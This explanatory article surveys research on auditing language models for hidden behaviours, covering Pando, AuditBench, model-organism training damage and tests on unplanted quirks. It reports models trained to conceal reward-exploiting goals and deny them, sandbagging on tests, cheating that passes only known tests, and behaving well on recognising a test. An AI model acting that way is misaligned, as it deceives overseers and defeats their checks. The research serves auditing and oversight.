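Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any white-box tool could improve an auditor's predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here, I is the amount of information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the auditor could learn from the input itself, the earlier answers and the stated reasons. Internal information can therefore help only as far as it adds to what the answers reveal about the output. I is measured in nats, and a yes/no answer that is equally likely to go either way contains about 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and if it adds none, the gain is zero.

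For example, an auditor who already has the loan model's answers for all eight applicants can predict every decision. A drawing of the tree would show whether the lender asks about income or the guarantor first, but it could not improve the predictions, so I is zero.

The formula limits how much the best possible auditor can gain from a tool. A real auditor may gain less, or do worse if the tool is distracting. The formula also applies only to the tool's output, not to the weights. The weights determine every answer, so an auditor who could read them perfectly would have predicted all of Pando's test answers. The small gains in the table show that the tools extracted little of this information in a usable form.

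To see why, Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule accounted for an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and an extra 19% in the scores from gradients. For the sparse autoencoder methods and the logit lens, a simpler version of the tuned lens, it accounted for about 2% or less. Some of their scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. An auditor learns little from seeing that the model represents the car's colour, since the colour is already in the prompt.

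Better engineering did not help much. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours testing 78 versions of the auditor, and the best one was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

Pando's auditors knew what kind of decision each model was making, but in an auditing game, the auditor also has to discover what is wrong with the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. It also cites a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

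People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, and four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

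The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most tests the auditor also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools needed no access to weights or activations. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of an answer and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. Each tool came in two versions, one in which the auditor wrote its own prompts and one in which a helper model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

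| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The three sampling tools, with the auditor's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three sampling tools with generated prompts outperformed every white-box tool. The best white-box tools were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and steering towards answers that reveal the behaviour. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall.

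An auditor with only a public chat window could not use every one of the best-performing methods, because text completion and user sampling require control over the prompt's format. A company could provide this control without sharing its weights, so auditors may find it easier to get than white-box access.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, some only on examples of good denials and others with a method called KTO, which also penalises admissions.

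| Source of the behaviour | Training against admissions | White-box tools compared with chat alone, on average | Text completion with generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Good examples only | about the same | modest gain |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse | at most 2.1 points better |

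Researchers who tested only the models in the top row would have concluded that white-box tools help, while those who tested only the models in the bottom row would have concluded that hardly anything does. Text completion also succeeded partly because of how the test was set up, since models trained on documents readily produce more text like those documents. Nobody knows which row's models are most like a future model that has learned to hide something without being trained to.

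### When an auditor can't use good evidence

A tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the auditor, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found several causes in the investigation records.

The auditor sometimes hardly used a tool, and sometimes a tool misled it. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool without generated prompts. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these.

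The auditor also failed to turn clues into the right guess. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder's output included a good clue, items about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

In another case, the sparse autoencoder clearly helped. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about particular laws. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder showed items about regulation and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy and discover the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs. However, activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and prefilling and text completion with generated prompts led to success in 15 each.

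The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might get more out of every tool. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as auditors become more capable. If it does, the ranking of the tools could also change, because a better auditor could do for itself what the generated prompts did for Haiku.

### Test models damaged by their training

Tests like Pando and AuditBench use model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that this training often damages the models in other ways, and that the damage can affect which tools seem to work.

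In 80 of Pando's models that had learned to answer without giving reasons, the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% would mean that another AI model could not tell it from the original's. In one example, the model produced nothing when asked to explain a decision. This damage may have made questioning look less useful in Pando than it would be with an undamaged model.

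Wang and colleagues then taught the same hidden rules to fresh copies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. This avoided most of the damage, and the logit lens became more useful on the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. Similarly, in a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly when a model's abilities were closer to the original's. A white-box tool's poor result may therefore be partly due to the test model. However, these are correlations and do not establish that the damage caused the tools to fail.

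They also built their own models with biases that a medical AI could plausibly learn. One kind chose rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis more often for women, another recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third gave Asian patients lower doses. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. For the racial bias, the auditor scored higher with each of the three white-box tools (sparse autoencoders, honesty steering, and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words) than with questioning alone. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

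Questioning worked much better on models that stated their bias openly. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model's written reasoning cited the patient's sex, age or race as a reason. This frequency had a correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's performance without white-box tools. Pando, which deliberately varied whether models gave true reasons, also found that questioning worked best when they did.

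More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more about models with the racial bias when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about models with the gender bias when they had kept more of their conversational ability. Restoring lost knowledge and abilities makes a test fairer, but not necessarily easier for either approach.

Training data can also contain errors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs for their KTO models, the target reply was a user's message. The models had learned to continue past the end of an answer and make up the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the results above come from the corrected models.

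### Behaviours that nobody planted

Even an undamaged model organism may be a poor guide to ordinary models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on odd behaviours that language models already had. An AI investigator read models' answers to real users' prompts and flagged anything unexpected. For each flagged answer, it edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reran the model on each version, and recorded which edits changed the behaviour.

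In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), that adds "min" to a random whole number from 0 to "max" − 1. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names had caused it.

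Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test white-box tools. An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some copies could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved predictions about either of the two main models tested. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

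The tools changed the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This helps to explain why such tools do better in auditing games. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, the word may appear in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor only has to look for something that doesn't belong. Nothing stood out in this way in Gemma's mistake, because the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, and the question was whether they affected its answer.

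Some researchers defend white-box tools as a source of ideas that other methods can check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

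The test has two limits that favour black-box methods. First, it allowed only tools that read activations, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. It therefore did not evaluate activation patching, steering, or methods that trace a model's weights. Second, it included only behaviours that someone could explain by editing a prompt, and an auditor can investigate those by running the edited prompt. A complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

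Auditors most need internal information when editing the prompt cannot settle a question. For example, a company may want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, when its answers never mention one. Removing every sign of a test might also change other things about the prompt, so a change in behaviour would not prove that recognising the test was the cause. Karvonen and colleagues consider the tools' failure on easier questions a bad sign for these harder ones, but they cannot check this because the harder questions have no known answers.
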